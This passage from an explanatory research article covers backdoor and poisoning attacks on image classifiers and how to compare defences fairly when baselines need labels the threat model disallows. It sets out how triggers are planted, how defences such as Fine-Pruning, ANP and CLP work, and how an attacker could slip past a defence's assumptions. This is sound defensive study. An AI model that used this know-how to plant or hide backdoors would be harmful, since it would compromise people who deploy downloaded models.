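# Fair Comparison of AI Defences When Baselines Need Data the Threat Model Forbids

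## What data a defender has, and how defences are scored

People who need an image classifier often download a trained one, because training from scratch takes a lot of data and computing time. Suppose a user downloads a road-sign classifier from a provider they do not know, and has a few thousand unlabelled photographs from the streets where the classifier will run. The provider may have planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input pattern switches on, and the user wants to remove any backdoor before using the model. Researchers have published dozens of methods for doing this, but many need correctly labelled photographs.

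Whether a method suits this user depends on the threat model, the stated assumptions about what the attacker can do and what the defender has and knows. The access setting is the part of the threat model that lists the data, labels and models the defender may use. Defences with different access settings solve different problems, so a table that ranks them side by side needs careful reading.

### Backdoors, adversarial perturbations and data poisoning

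In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) planted a backdoor in a road-sign classifier. The attacker puts a small pattern, the trigger, on some training images, gives those images a wrong label, and trains the network on the mixture. A yellow Post-it note on a stop sign set off the backdoor, but accuracy on unmarked signs fell by less than 1%, so a user who tests such a model on ordinary photographs finds nothing wrong. Retraining may not help. After Gu and colleagues retrained a backdoored US classifier on Swedish signs, the trigger still lowered its accuracy by 25% on average. The attacker may also need very few altered images. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) describes a face-recognition attack that succeeded more than 90% of the time with about one poisoned image in 10,000.

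An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a model misclassify it. It can work even if the attacker had no part in training the model. Most perturbations are made for a single image, but a universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that changes the model's output on a large share of images. It looks much like a backdoor trigger, except that the attacker finds it in a finished model instead of choosing any pattern and training the model to respond to it.

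Data poisoning means tampering with the training set. Older poisoning attacks aimed to make the model worse in general, which a user with labelled test images could notice. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, point out that a user cannot detect backdoors this way, because accuracy on clean images stays high. Poisoning and backdoors overlap, since most attackers plant backdoors by poisoning data. But an attacker who controls the whole training process can also set the weights by hand, which leaves no poisoned images to find.

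### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

Researchers score a backdoor defence with two numbers. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on unattacked inputs. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants.

Take a test set of 1,000 photographs, 100 for each of ten kinds of sign, and a trigger that is meant to make every sign read as "speed limit". The downloaded model gets 930 photographs right, so its clean accuracy is 93%. The researcher then adds the trigger to the 900 photographs that do not show speed-limit signs. The model calls 882 of them speed-limit signs, an ASR of 98%. The same two tests on other models might give these results:

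| Model | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| As downloaded | 93% | 98% |
| After a successful defence | 91% | 3% |
| Ruined: answers "stop" to everything | 10% | 0% |
| Ruined: answers "speed limit" to everything | 10% | 100% |

The researcher leaves out the 100 real speed-limit signs because a model that ignored the trigger would still correctly classify them as speed-limit signs. Counting them would give a perfect model an ASR of 10%. Guo and colleagues exclude the target class for this reason, but the formula in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers the whole test distribution, with no stated exclusion. This choice alone can cause small differences in ASR between papers.

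The third row has the best ASR in the table but is useless. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) reports a similar result from removing neurons from a face-recognition network whose attacker had prepared for that defence. ASR eventually fell, but by then clean accuracy was below 23%. *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) reports a result like the fourth row, in which ASR under some attacks jumped to 100% when nearly the whole network was pruned.

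Less extreme trade-offs are more common and harder to judge. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) retrained backdoored models on the same 500 clean images at two learning rates. The lower rate cut ASR by 85 percentage points on average and accuracy by 3.5 points; the higher rate cut ASR by 95 points and accuracy by 7. Reporting only ASR would make the higher rate look plainly better. Guo and colleagues therefore require "harmless removal", meaning an ASR near zero with accuracy close to its level before the removal.

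The user with the unlabelled photographs cannot compute either number. Clean accuracy needs true labels, and ASR needs the trigger, which only the attacker knows. Researchers can compute both because they planted the backdoor themselves.

### A ladder of access settings

Some terms come from domain adaptation, which studies moving models from one data distribution to another. The source domain is the distribution a model was first trained on, and the target domain is the one it will be used on. The table orders the common access settings roughly from least to most access.

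| What the defender has | Who might be in this position |
|---|---|
| The model only | An outside auditor, or a user with no suitable images |
| The model and unlabelled out-of-distribution images | A user who can collect pictures, but none like the training data |
| The model and unlabelled target data | The user with street photographs |
| Labelled source data and unlabelled target data | A company moving its own model to a new country |
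| The model and a small clean labelled set | A customer who can pay someone to check and label a few hundred images |
| The full training set, possibly poisoned | A developer who trains on data gathered from strangers |
| Examples of the attack | An investigator who has recovered the trigger |

Even "the model only" can mean two quite different levels of access. In *STEP* (2026), a method for audio models, the defender is an auditor who can send inputs to a deployed system but sees only the predicted label. Zheng and colleagues assume the defender holds the weights and can edit them, which allows repair as well as detection.

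A defender can use unlabelled images to train a second network to copy the first one's outputs. If none of the images contains the trigger, the second network has little chance to copy the backdoor. *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (Pang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) tests this with images from the training distribution and with unrelated ones. When the images come from a new target domain, the task is source-free adaptation, which means fitting a trained model to unlabelled target data without any source data. *AdaptGuard* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2023) studies defences for this setting under the name model adaptation. Ordinary domain adaptation also allows the labelled source data, which is a large addition, but a defender who got that data from a malicious provider cannot assume it is clean.

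The phrase "source only" has two meanings in this literature. Source-only access means having labelled source data but no target data, as when a developer finishes a model before knowing where customers will use it. In results tables, including those of Sheng and colleagues, a row marked "source only" gives the scores of the source model before any adaptation. The row does not indicate what data a defender could use.

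Researchers disagree about how realistic a small clean labelled set is. Pang and colleagues call the requirement unrealistic because end users often cannot get the training data. Xiang and colleagues reply in effect that the defender needs only some labelled examples from the same classes, not the training data itself. If the provider trained a dog-breed classifier on one database, for example, the defender can use another. This answers the objection for dog breeds but helps less with the street photographs, where the user has plenty of images but no one to label them. Xiang and colleagues also suggest sorting unlabelled images by the model's own predictions, which then serve as pseudo-labels in place of true labels. This works only as well as the model does on those images.

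A defence's clean-data budget is the number or share of verified clean samples it receives. This budget can be very small. In *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2025), the defender has ten clean images per class and also controls the training process, so one defender can fit more than one setting in the table. *SCR* (2026) likewise gives the defender the full suspect training set and a small labelled clean reference set, and describes the reference set as a common assumption.

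Other work on suspect training sets allows no clean data. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026), the attacker changes 1,500 of 50,000 labels but none of the images. The defender sees the images and labels but has no trusted sample to check them against. The defender in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) controls training but has no additional samples. By contrast, *SoK* (2025), a study of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, assumes a clean holdout set under every threat model it covers. Terms such as "white-box" (full view of the model) and "black-box" (queries only) therefore do not specify what data a defender has.

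The ladder is only a rough order, because a full training set of unknown purity is far larger than 500 clean images but gives the defender no sample of behaviour known to be normal. In a second paper, *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Detection*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020) state that defences which work before or during training are not directly comparable with those that work on a finished model.

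The most generous assumption is that the defender has examples of the attack. A US government research programme let entrants build detectors from sample networks labelled as backdoored or clean, but Xiang and colleagues call such information unrealistic in practice. Zheng and colleagues measured how strongly each part of a network reacted to the trigger. They used this measurement to understand the backdoor, but ruled it out as a defence because a defender would not have the trigger.

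### Why the standard defences need labels

The same few methods appear as baselines in paper after paper.

Fine-tuning continues training the suspect model on clean images. Each step changes the weights to reduce the error between the model's output and the true label, so the defender needs labelled images. Fine-tuning can also leave the backdoor in place, because neurons that respond only to the trigger are inactive on clean images and their weights do not change. On road signs, Liu and colleagues found that it reduced ASR only from 99% to 92%.

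Fine-Pruning, which Liu and colleagues proposed as the remedy, runs clean images through the network and removes the neurons that respond least. It stops pruning when accuracy on a validation set drops below a chosen level, then fine-tunes the remaining network. Ranking the neurons needs only images, but the stopping rule and the fine-tuning need labels. In a speech-recognition test, Fine-Pruning reduced the attack success rate from 77% to 2%, while fine-tuning alone reduced it to 44%.

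*Neural Attention Distillation* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) introduces the defence of the same name, NAD. The defender fine-tunes a copy of the suspect model to serve as a teacher, then trains the original so that its attention maps, which show where in an image each layer responds, match the teacher's. Both steps use labels, the second because its loss adds an ordinary classification error to the mismatch between the maps. Average ASR over six attacks fell from 99% to 7%, and accuracy fell by 2.7 points.

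Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), the method of Wu and Wang, rests on an observation about weights. If one nudges the weights of a backdoored network in the most damaging direction, it collapses sooner than a clean network does, and tends to output the attacker's target label even with no trigger in sight. ANP searches for a mask $m$ over the neurons that keeps the error low with and without such a nudge $\delta$. Leaving out the bias terms, it solves

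$$\min_{m}\;\Big[\alpha L(m) + (1-\alpha)\max_{\delta} L(m+\delta)\Big],$$

where $\alpha$ sets the balance, and then removes the neurons with low mask values. The error $L$ is the classification loss on clean labelled images, so both terms need labels. With 500 images, ANP cut average ASR by 96 points and accuracy by 1.5.

Adversarial training defends against adversarial perturbations. For each training image, it searches for the small change that most increases the model's error, then trains the model to give the right answer on the changed image. The usual version needs the true label for both steps, but Sheng and colleagues used a pseudo-label instead.

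Channel Lipschitz pruning (CLP), from Zheng and colleagues, uses no data. Each layer of a convolutional network consists of channels, and a channel that detects a trigger must react strongly to a small change in the image. A channel's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in the input that caused it. CLP computes an upper bound on this constant from the weights alone. Within each layer, it removes every channel whose bound exceeds the layer's mean by more than $u$ standard deviations, with $u = 3$ in the main experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Average ASR over seven attacks fell from 98.7% to 2.8%, and accuracy fell by 0.7 points. The defender must still choose $u$, and the best value for one other network design was about 9.

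CLP is an exception because it needs no data. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, lists the inputs that 32 defences take. Of these, 23 take a sample of clean data, and only three, including CLP, take only the model.

Suppose a researcher designs a defence for the user with the street photographs. Reviewers will expect a comparison with fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning, NAD and ANP. All four need disallowed data, meaning data or labels that the defender does not have under the paper's own access setting. If the researcher supplies the labels anyway, the older methods become privileged baselines, and the table compares methods that had different resources. In an equal-access comparison, every method would use only what one access setting allows, for tuning as well as training, and none of the four could run in its original form. Most existing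 methods were built for a higher rung of the ladder, so a method built for a lower rung has to be compared with them.

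## What an unequal comparison can prove, and what theory says labels are worth

The user with the street photographs has no labels, so they cannot answer their question directly from a results table with a privileged baseline. We can still use a little algebra to work out what the table establishes.

Let $R(\text{method}, \text{access})$ be a robustness score where higher is better, such as accuracy under attack or 100 minus the ASR. The new method is $M$ and the baseline is $B$. Access $u$ means unlabelled data only, and access $l$ adds labels. The table reports $R(M,u)$ and $R(B,l)$, but the user needs to compare $R(M,u)$ with $R(B,u)$.

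### The gap identity

Adding and subtracting $R(B,u)$ gives

$$R(M,u)-R(B,l)=\underbrace{\big[R(M,u)-R(B,u)\big]}_{\text{equal-access gap}}-\underbrace{\big[R(B,l)-R(B,u)\big]}_{\text{worth of the labels to } B}$$

The published gap is the equal-access gap minus the baseline's gain from the extra data. In an invented example, the new method scores 62 without labels, and the baseline scores 60 with labels and 48 without. The published lead is 2 points, the equal-access lead is 14, and the baseline gains 12 from the labels, so $2 = 14 - 12$.

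The table shows only the 2-point lead. That could come from an equal-access lead of 3 points and labels worth 1 point, or from an equal-access deficit of 5 points if the labels somehow worsened the baseline's result by 7 points. Four rules follow from the identity and its mirror image.

| Who had the extra data | Who scored higher | What follows at equal access |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | New method | The new method leads by at least the published gap, if the extra data did not hurt the baseline |
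| Baseline | Baseline | Nothing about rank |
| New method | Baseline | The baseline leads by at least the published gap, if the extra data did not hurt the new method |
| New method | New method | Nothing about rank |

The rules apply to one score at a time, so a reader has to apply them separately to clean accuracy and ASR. They also require stable scores, and a 2-point gap between two single training runs may be chance.

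Readers most easily misread the second row. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the new method scores 58 and the privileged baseline 60. If the baseline would fall to 48 without labels, the new method is 10 points better for the user with the photographs, but if the baseline would fall only to 59, the new method is 1 point worse. The user can't distinguish these cases from the table, but can see what the older method could achieve if someone paid for labels, which may be useful for a different decision.

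### Baselines that cannot run without labels

Fine-tuning, NAD and ANP all minimise an error that the defender computes from true labels. For these methods, $R(B,u)$ is undefined until someone specifies a substitute for the labels, and the choice of substitute can determine the result.

Wang, Hazimeh and colleagues (2024) faced this problem with adversarial training in *DART*. They studied ordinary domain adaptation, where the target images have no labels for adversarial training to use, so they ran two substitutes. The first was adversarial training on the source images alone. For the second, they trained an ordinary domain-adaptation model, used its predictions as pseudo-labels for the target images, and ran adversarial training on the pseudo-labelled images.

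On VisDA, a benchmark that pairs synthetic with real images, the source-only version kept 28.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and the pseudo-label version kept 69.6%. The new method, DART, kept 71.3% in its basic form. Its lead over adversarial training is therefore about 43 points or less than 2, depending on which version stands in for it.

The pseudo-label version also beat two published methods for the same task, which kept 51.2% and 46.2%. Wang and colleagues say earlier work on the task had not tried this baseline. On OfficeHome, a set of everyday objects, a pseudo-label version of TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, scored 40.6%, while DART's three variants ranged from 39.6% to 41.6%. None of these scores is strictly label-free, because the team tuned every method on a small labelled target set.

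Pseudo-labels suit some baselines better than others. Adversarial training alters each image before training the model to reproduce the pseudo-label, so the model has something to learn. Plain fine-tuning trains a suspect model to reproduce its own predictions on unaltered images, which leaves little error to reduce and will probably change the model little. A paper that reports "fine-tuning with pseudo-labels" as its equal-access baseline may therefore be comparing its defence with a method that has little effect.

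### When extra data hurts

If a new method beats a baseline that had extra data, we can conclude that it would also win with equal access only if the extra data did not hurt the baseline. More data never makes an ideal learner worse, because it can ignore whatever is unhelpful, but a fixed algorithm uses everything it receives and can do worse as a result. Whether the extra data hurt therefore depends on the baseline, the data and how competently the researcher ran the baseline.

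Extra training data can lower a defence's accuracy if it comes from the wrong domain. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, added unlabelled web images to CIFAR-10 and trained the same network on different amounts. With 200,000 extra images, accuracy under their strongest attack was 53.4%. With 500,000 it fell to 49.0%, below the 52.6% that TRADES reached with no extra images. Accuracy on unattacked images also fell, from 85.9% to 78.3%. The team attributed the drop to the many images in the larger set that did not resemble CIFAR-10. A researcher who trains a baseline on labelled source images and then tests it on the target domain risks the same effect.

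Adversarial training on a very small labelled set can also make a model less robust. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022) reports that stronger adversarial training increased the error under attack in image experiments with only 20 or 50 training samples, but helped when there were enough samples. A baseline given a few dozen labelled images may therefore be less robust than a model with no defence.

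Two theoretical papers examine clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on unattacked inputs. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020) analysed adversarially trained classifiers on a mixture of two normal distributions. More data helped against a weak adversary. Against a medium one, more data made the classifier worse over some range before improving it again, and against a strong one it hurt almost from the start. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) proved that more data can widen the difference in clean error between robust and ordinary models. Because these results cover only simple models and clean accuracy, they weaken the inference for a table's clean-accuracy column but not for its robustness column.

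The baseline may also break because of a bad learning rate or a setting its designers never intended, as ANP did in the tables published with AdaptGuard. With the invented scores of 62 and 60, if the broken baseline would have scored 67 without the labels, the gap is $2 = -5 - (-7)$. The new method then leads by 2 points in the table but would trail by 5 in an equal-access comparison.

Two checks make this less likely. The researcher can rerun the baseline in the setting it was designed for and confirm that it reaches its published score. The table can also include the undefended model, because beating a privileged baseline proves very little if that baseline scores below no defence at all.

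### When the new method has the extra data

The roles can also be reversed. If the new method has the labels and the baseline does not, the identity becomes

$$R(M,l)-R(B,u)=\big[R(M,u)-R(B,u)\big]+\big[R(M,l)-R(M,u)\big]$$

The extra data now adds to the published gap, making the new method look better than it is. The same holds for any other extra data, including unlabelled images.

*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) is a well-documented example of an unequal comparison. Its method, robust self-training, trains an ordinary classifier on labelled images, uses it to pseudo-label a large unlabelled set, and then trains a robust model on both sets. With 500,000 extra images, the method reached 62.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, against 55.4% for TRADES without them. The robust training step was also TRADES, and the paper attributed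 the 7-point gain to the extra images. With equal access to data, the gap between the methods was close to zero. This doesn't undermine the paper, because it set out to measure the value of unlabelled data.

Carmon and colleagues' results for certified robustness, meaning accuracy that a proof guarantees against every permitted perturbation, show how to separate the effect of extra data from the effect of method. Robust self-training reached 63.8%, and the best earlier single model reached 53.9%. Carmon and colleagues added one row to the table for their own model, trained with the same configuration but no extra images, and it reached 58.6%. About 5 of the 10 points therefore came from the data and about 5 from other differences in method. RobustBench, a leaderboard for robust models, also marks entries that used extra data to help readers distinguish the two effects.

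### Why robustness needs more data

The identity does not show how much labels are likely to be worth. Theory gives an answer for adversarial perturbations, but only under strong assumptions.

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) asked whether robust learning needs more examples in principle. They asked because an adversarially trained network classified almost every CIFAR-10 training image correctly under attack but only 47% of the test images, and ordinary training shows no such gap on this dataset.

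They analysed a two-class problem. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input $x$ has $d$ coordinates drawn from a normal distribution with mean $y\theta^*$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The vector $\theta^*$ has length $\sqrt d$, so a typical coordinate carries a signal of size 1. The noise $\sigma$ can be as large as a constant times $d^{1/4}$. One coordinate then reveals almost nothing about the class, but all $d$ together reveal it reliably. In this setting Schmidt and colleagues proved three things:

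- One labelled example is enough for ordinary classification. Using $w = yx$ as the weights of a linear classifier gives an error of at most 1% with high probability.
- If an attacker can shift every coordinate by up to $\varepsilon$, the average of $n$ labelled examples gives a robust error of at most 1% with high probability once $n \ge c\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$. This holds for $\varepsilon$ between $\tfrac14 d^{-1/4}$ and $\tfrac14$.
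- No learning algorithm can do much better. If $\theta^*$ is itself random, $\sigma = c_1 d^{1/4}$ and $n \le c_2\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$, every algorithm has an expected robust error of at least $\tfrac12(1-1/d)$. A classifier that always gives the same answer does about as well.

A rough calculation shows where the $\sqrt d$ comes from. After averaging $n$ examples, each weight is the true mean plus noise of size about $\sigma/\sqrt n$. An unattacked input scores about $d$ on the correct side. The attacker pushes each coordinate by $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by up to about $\varepsilon d(1+\sigma/\sqrt n)$. To keep the reduction below $d$, $\varepsilon\sigma/\sqrt n$ must be below about 1, so the learner needs $n$ of order $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$, which is $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$. If the number of coordinates grows a hundredfold, robust learning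 needs ten times as many examples, while ordinary learning still needs only one example.

The size of the gap depends on the data. In a second model, every coordinate is $+1$ or $-1$. Linear classifiers again need many examples to become robust, but a classifier that first rounds each coordinate back to $+1$ or $-1$ undoes the attack and needs no more examples than ordinary learning. The team saw something similar on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with nearly all black or white pixels.

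The lower bound applies to a learner that trains from scratch and faces small changes to its inputs. It does not apply to repairing a downloaded model or to backdoors, whose triggers may change a few pixels a lot.

### How far pseudo-labels close the gap

The theorems of Schmidt and colleagues count labelled examples. In 2019 two teams showed independently that most of those examples do not need labels.

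Carmon and colleagues used the same two-class model, scaled so that ordinary learning needs $n_0$ labelled examples instead of one. They proved that $n_0$ labelled examples and at least

$$288\, n_0\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$$

unlabelled ones bring the expected robust error of self-training down to 0.001 or less, as long as $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$ is above a fixed constant. With labels on everything, their guarantee needs the same expression with 4 in place of 288. Self-training thus uses more examples by a constant factor, 72 in these particular bounds, but it needs no more labels than ordinary learning does. Uesato and colleagues proved a similar result for the original scaling, in which one labelled example and $c\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ unlabelled ones give a robust error of at most 1% with high probability.

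The proof works because pseudo-labels only need to be right somewhat more often than wrong. Self-training multiplies each unlabelled input by its pseudo-label and averages the results. Correct pseudo-labels contribute the true mean, wrong ones contribute its opposite, and the noise averages out. Carmon and colleagues show that the correct share exceeds the wrong share by at least one sixth, so at least about 58% are correct. With enough inputs, the average points in nearly the right direction.

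If only a fraction $\alpha$ of the unlabelled data is relevant to the task, the learner needs $1/\alpha$ times as many relevant examples. When half the data is irrelevant, the learner needs twice as many relevant examples and so four times as many examples in total.

Both teams also measured how much labels help on real images. Uesato and colleagues kept 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10 and removed the rest. Carmon and colleagues used SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers with a labelled core and a large additional set. They ran their method with and without the labels on the additional images. The table gives accuracy under attack.

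| Experiment | Labelled images only | Extra images with pseudo-labels | Extra images with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues, CIFAR-10: 4,000 labelled, 32,000 extra | 32.5% | 54.1% | 55.5% |
| Carmon and colleagues, SVHN: 73,000 labelled, 531,000 extra | 75.3% | 86.0% | 86.4% |

The images added about 22 points in one experiment and 11 in the other. True labels on those images added 1.4 and 0.4 points. In a separate test by Uesato and colleagues, robust accuracy stayed nearly level as the error rate of the pseudo-labels rose from 7% to 23%.

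These experiments are old, and their CIFAR-10 scores are of historical interest only, but few others isolate the value of labels so cleanly. They are evidence that $R(B,l)-R(B,u)$ is small when $B$ is adversarial training and the defender already has several thousand correct labels. Both teams argue that extra labels add little because robustness to small perturbations means that a prediction stays the same around each input, which a learner can check without knowing the true class.

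The figure may not apply to other tables. In both experiments, a model trained on clean, correctly labelled data produced the pseudo-labels, and a user with a suspect model doesn't have one. A backdoored model may still label ordinary photographs well, since its clean accuracy is high, but neither team tested this. Some of the "unlabelled" data also depended on labels. For their main CIFAR-10 experiments, both teams used classifiers trained to recognise the CIFAR-10 classes to choose extra images from a huge web collection. Carmon and colleagues found that training with 8,000 labels and 500,000 of these images beat training on all 50,000 labels, but the choice of images already reflected what the classifier had learned about the classes.

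### Labelled and unlabelled sample sizes in general

Results for two normal distributions might not carry over to other data. In *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability* (2022), Attias, Hanneke and Mansour asked how many labelled and unlabelled examples are enough for any distribution.

The answer depends on how flexible the family of classifiers is. The usual measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of points to which the family can assign every possible pattern of labels. Attias and colleagues use a stricter count, $\mathrm{VC}_U$, in which the classifier must also give the same label to every permitted perturbation of each point. A third measure, $\mathrm{RS}_U$, counts points that an attacker could reach from either of two clean inputs. The three satisfy $\mathrm{VC}_U \le \mathrm{RS}_U \le \mathrm{VC}$, and the differences can be arbitrarily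 large.

Suppose first that some classifier in the family makes no errors even under attack. Write $e$ for the robust error the learner will accept and $\delta$ for the permitted chance of failure. Attias and colleagues prove that

$$O\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{VC}_U}{e}\log^2\frac{\mathrm{VC}_U}{e}+\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{e}\right)$$

labelled examples are enough, together with about as many unlabelled examples as a fully supervised learner would need labelled ones. A supervised learner needs at least on the order of $\mathrm{RS}_U/e$ labels. For one family with $\mathrm{VC}_U = 0$ and $\mathrm{RS}_U = n$, the number of labels falls from order $n$ to a constant, for a fixed $e$ and $\delta$. The total amount of data does not shrink, because labelled and unlabelled examples together must still number at least on the order of $\mathrm{RS}_U/e$ unless the learner already knows the distribution of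 inputs.

Their algorithm resembles self-training. It discounts any prediction an attacker could flip and uses the labelled data to find a classifier that is accurate on unattacked inputs. It then uses that classifier to label the unlabelled data and runs a robust supervised learner on the result.

The saving is smaller when no classifier in the family is perfect. Let $\eta$ be the lowest robust error in the family. With a number of labels governed by $\mathrm{VC}_U$, the algorithm guarantees an error of $3\eta + e$. Guaranteeing $\eta + e$ requires on the order of $\mathrm{RS}_U/e^2$ labels, even if the learner knows the distribution of inputs exactly. If the best classifier has a robust error of 5%, the smaller number of labels guarantees about 15%, and guaranteeing about 5% may require as many labels as supervised learning. For some families, a learner with few labels cannot get below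 about $1.5\eta$, which would be 7.5% here. The paper leaves open where the lowest achievable error lies between $1.5\eta$ and $3\eta$.

Work in 2025 and 2026 reduced the number of unlabelled examples needed. In the original result, that number could grow exponentially with the VC dimension, because the sample requirement of the best supervised learner then known could do so. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) removed this exponential growth for the case in which a perfect classifier exists, by training robust models on many random resamples of the data and taking a majority vote. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) proved the best possible rates both with and without a perfect classifier. Substituting its bound into the theorem of Attias and colleagues reduces the unlabelled requirement to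 order $(\mathrm{VC}+\log(1/\delta))/e$ when a perfect classifier exists.

Hanneke and Shaeiri conclude that robust learning needs no more data than ordinary learning in the worst case over distributions. This is compatible with the result of Schmidt and colleagues, which concerns a specific case, the two-class normal model. Linear classifiers in $d$ dimensions have a VC dimension of about $d$, so both kinds of learning need of order $d$ examples in the worst case. In the two-class normal model, ordinary learning needs one example and robust learning about $\sqrt d$, both well below $d$. A real dataset can likewise be easy for ordinary learning and harder for robust learning without contradicting either theorem.

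Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, compare the learner with the best classifier against slightly larger perturbations, with a radius of $(1+\gamma)r$ instead of $r$. This relaxation allows a simpler algorithm, which goes through every possible labelling of the unlabelled data, keeps one robust classifier for each labelling that some classifier can fit robustly, and uses the labelled data to choose among these classifiers. The number of labels it needs is close to that of Attias and colleagues. The algorithm is infeasible in practice, since even 100 unlabelled images have $2^{100}$ possible labellings.

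These theorems show how much information the data contains, but a particular baseline may be unable to extract it. Montasser points to simple cases in which robust training of a single model fails no matter how many examples it receives, which is why the newer algorithms combine many models. The theorems also assume clean data drawn from the distribution on which the model will be used, so they do not cover a poisoned training set or a change of domain.

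Wang and colleagues have a bound for a change of domain. In simplified form, for a classifier $h$, source data $S$ and target data $T$,

$$L_{\text{adv}}(h;T)\le L(h;S)+\sup_{\tilde T}\big[D(S,\tilde T)+2\gamma(S,\tilde T)\big]+\text{sampling error}$$

The left side is the error under attack on the target domain. On the right, $L(h;S)$ is the ordinary error on source data, and $\tilde T$ ranges over all permitted perturbations of the target examples. $D$ measures how easily the family of classifiers can distinguish source inputs from target inputs. The last term, $\gamma$, is the lowest combined error that any single classifier could achieve on both domains.

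Without target labels, a defender can estimate every part of this bound except $\gamma$. If the same sign means different things in two countries, $\gamma$ is large, and a defender cannot detect this from any amount of unlabelled data. DART replaces the missing labels with pseudo-labels, but a defender cannot use these to show that $\gamma$ is small. They evidently still help, since removing them reduced accuracy under attack from 79.5% to 60.6% on a task that moves from photographs to sketches.

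### Why a defence without data still needs assumptions

More data alone may not be enough to detect backdoors. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that detecting backdoored training examples is an ill-defined problem unless the defender assumes something about the data or the attack.

Their argument rests on examples. In one, they pasted hats onto cat pictures in an image classifier's training set and left the labels correct. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the model towards "cat". The hats work as a trigger, but cats in hats are plausible pictures, so a detector has no obvious reason to flag them. In another example, nobody tampered with the data, yet pasting a small tennis ball onto an image made a classifier trained on ordinary ImageNet predict "tennis ball". An attacker could use this exactly like a planted trigger. Without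 further assumptions, a trigger can't be distinguished from any other feature that a model has learned to rely on.

Existing defences therefore depend on assumptions, whether or not their designers state them. Khaddaj and colleagues sort these assumptions into four groups and describe how each can fail.

| Assumption | How it fails |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples form separate groups inside the network | An attacker who knows the defence can keep them mixed |
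| The trigger has a particular size or shape | A hat breaks such limits and still looks natural |
| Poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean ones | Some attacks that keep every label correct violate this |
| Features found in many examples are enough for good accuracy | Many useful features are rare, so the guarantee covers only a few poisoned examples |

They propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. A feature is strong if adding one more training example with that feature greatly changes the model's output on other examples that have it. They argue that if some natural feature were stronger than the trigger, it would itself make a better trigger, and there would be no reason for a defence to remove the planted one instead. To illustrate the definition, they put a red square on 1% of CIFAR-10 and trained 100,000 models on random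 halves of the data. Measuring strength this way requires the whole training set, which the user of a downloaded model does not have.

Khaddaj and colleagues argue from examples and do not prove a limit on any defence's score. Their argument also concerns finding poisoned examples, whereas a defence that retrains a model might weaken a backdoor without identifying it. A trusted labelled sample may also help by showing that hats do not normally indicate cats, but a few hundred images may contain no hats.

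A defence that uses no data therefore still relies on assumptions about the attack. CLP needs no images, but it assumes that the channels that detect a trigger are unusually sensitive, so an attacker who kept their sensitivity within the normal range would evade it. CLP relies on this assumption as fine-tuning relies on labelled images, but a list of the data each method used would omit it. Two defences with identical data can still face an unequal test if every attack in it satisfies one defence's assumptions and breaks the other's. An equal-access comparison needs to state what each method assumes about the trigger and include attacks that violate those assumptions.

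## Published comparisons in which baselines needed disallowed data

A team that designs a defence for users without labels has to decide what to do with older methods that need them. In published comparisons, some teams give the baseline labels and run it as usual, with or without marking in the results table which methods had them. Others drop the baseline, keep only the part that runs without labels, or re-run the baseline with a substitute such as pseudo-labels.

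Each choice leaves a different part of the gap identity unmeasured. The papers below are case reports, so they show how each choice affects a comparison but not how often researchers make it.

### Giving the baseline clean source data

AdaptGuard is for a user in the same position as the one with the street photographs, who has a downloaded source model and unlabelled target images. Sheng and colleagues assume that the provider may be malicious. Their method runs before adaptation. It discards the provider's weights and keeps only the model's predictions on the target images:

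1. The user sets up a student network with weights pre-trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and a random final layer.
2. The source model acts as teacher and assigns class probabilities to each target image. The student trains to reproduce these by minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.
3. Every few iterations, the user replaces each image's probabilities with a mixture of 60% of the old values and 40% of the student's own prediction. This dilutes the teacher's mistakes.
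4. The user also computes an adversarial perturbation of each image, with a pseudo-label in place of the true label. The student must give the same probabilities for the altered image, and both versions count equally in the loss.
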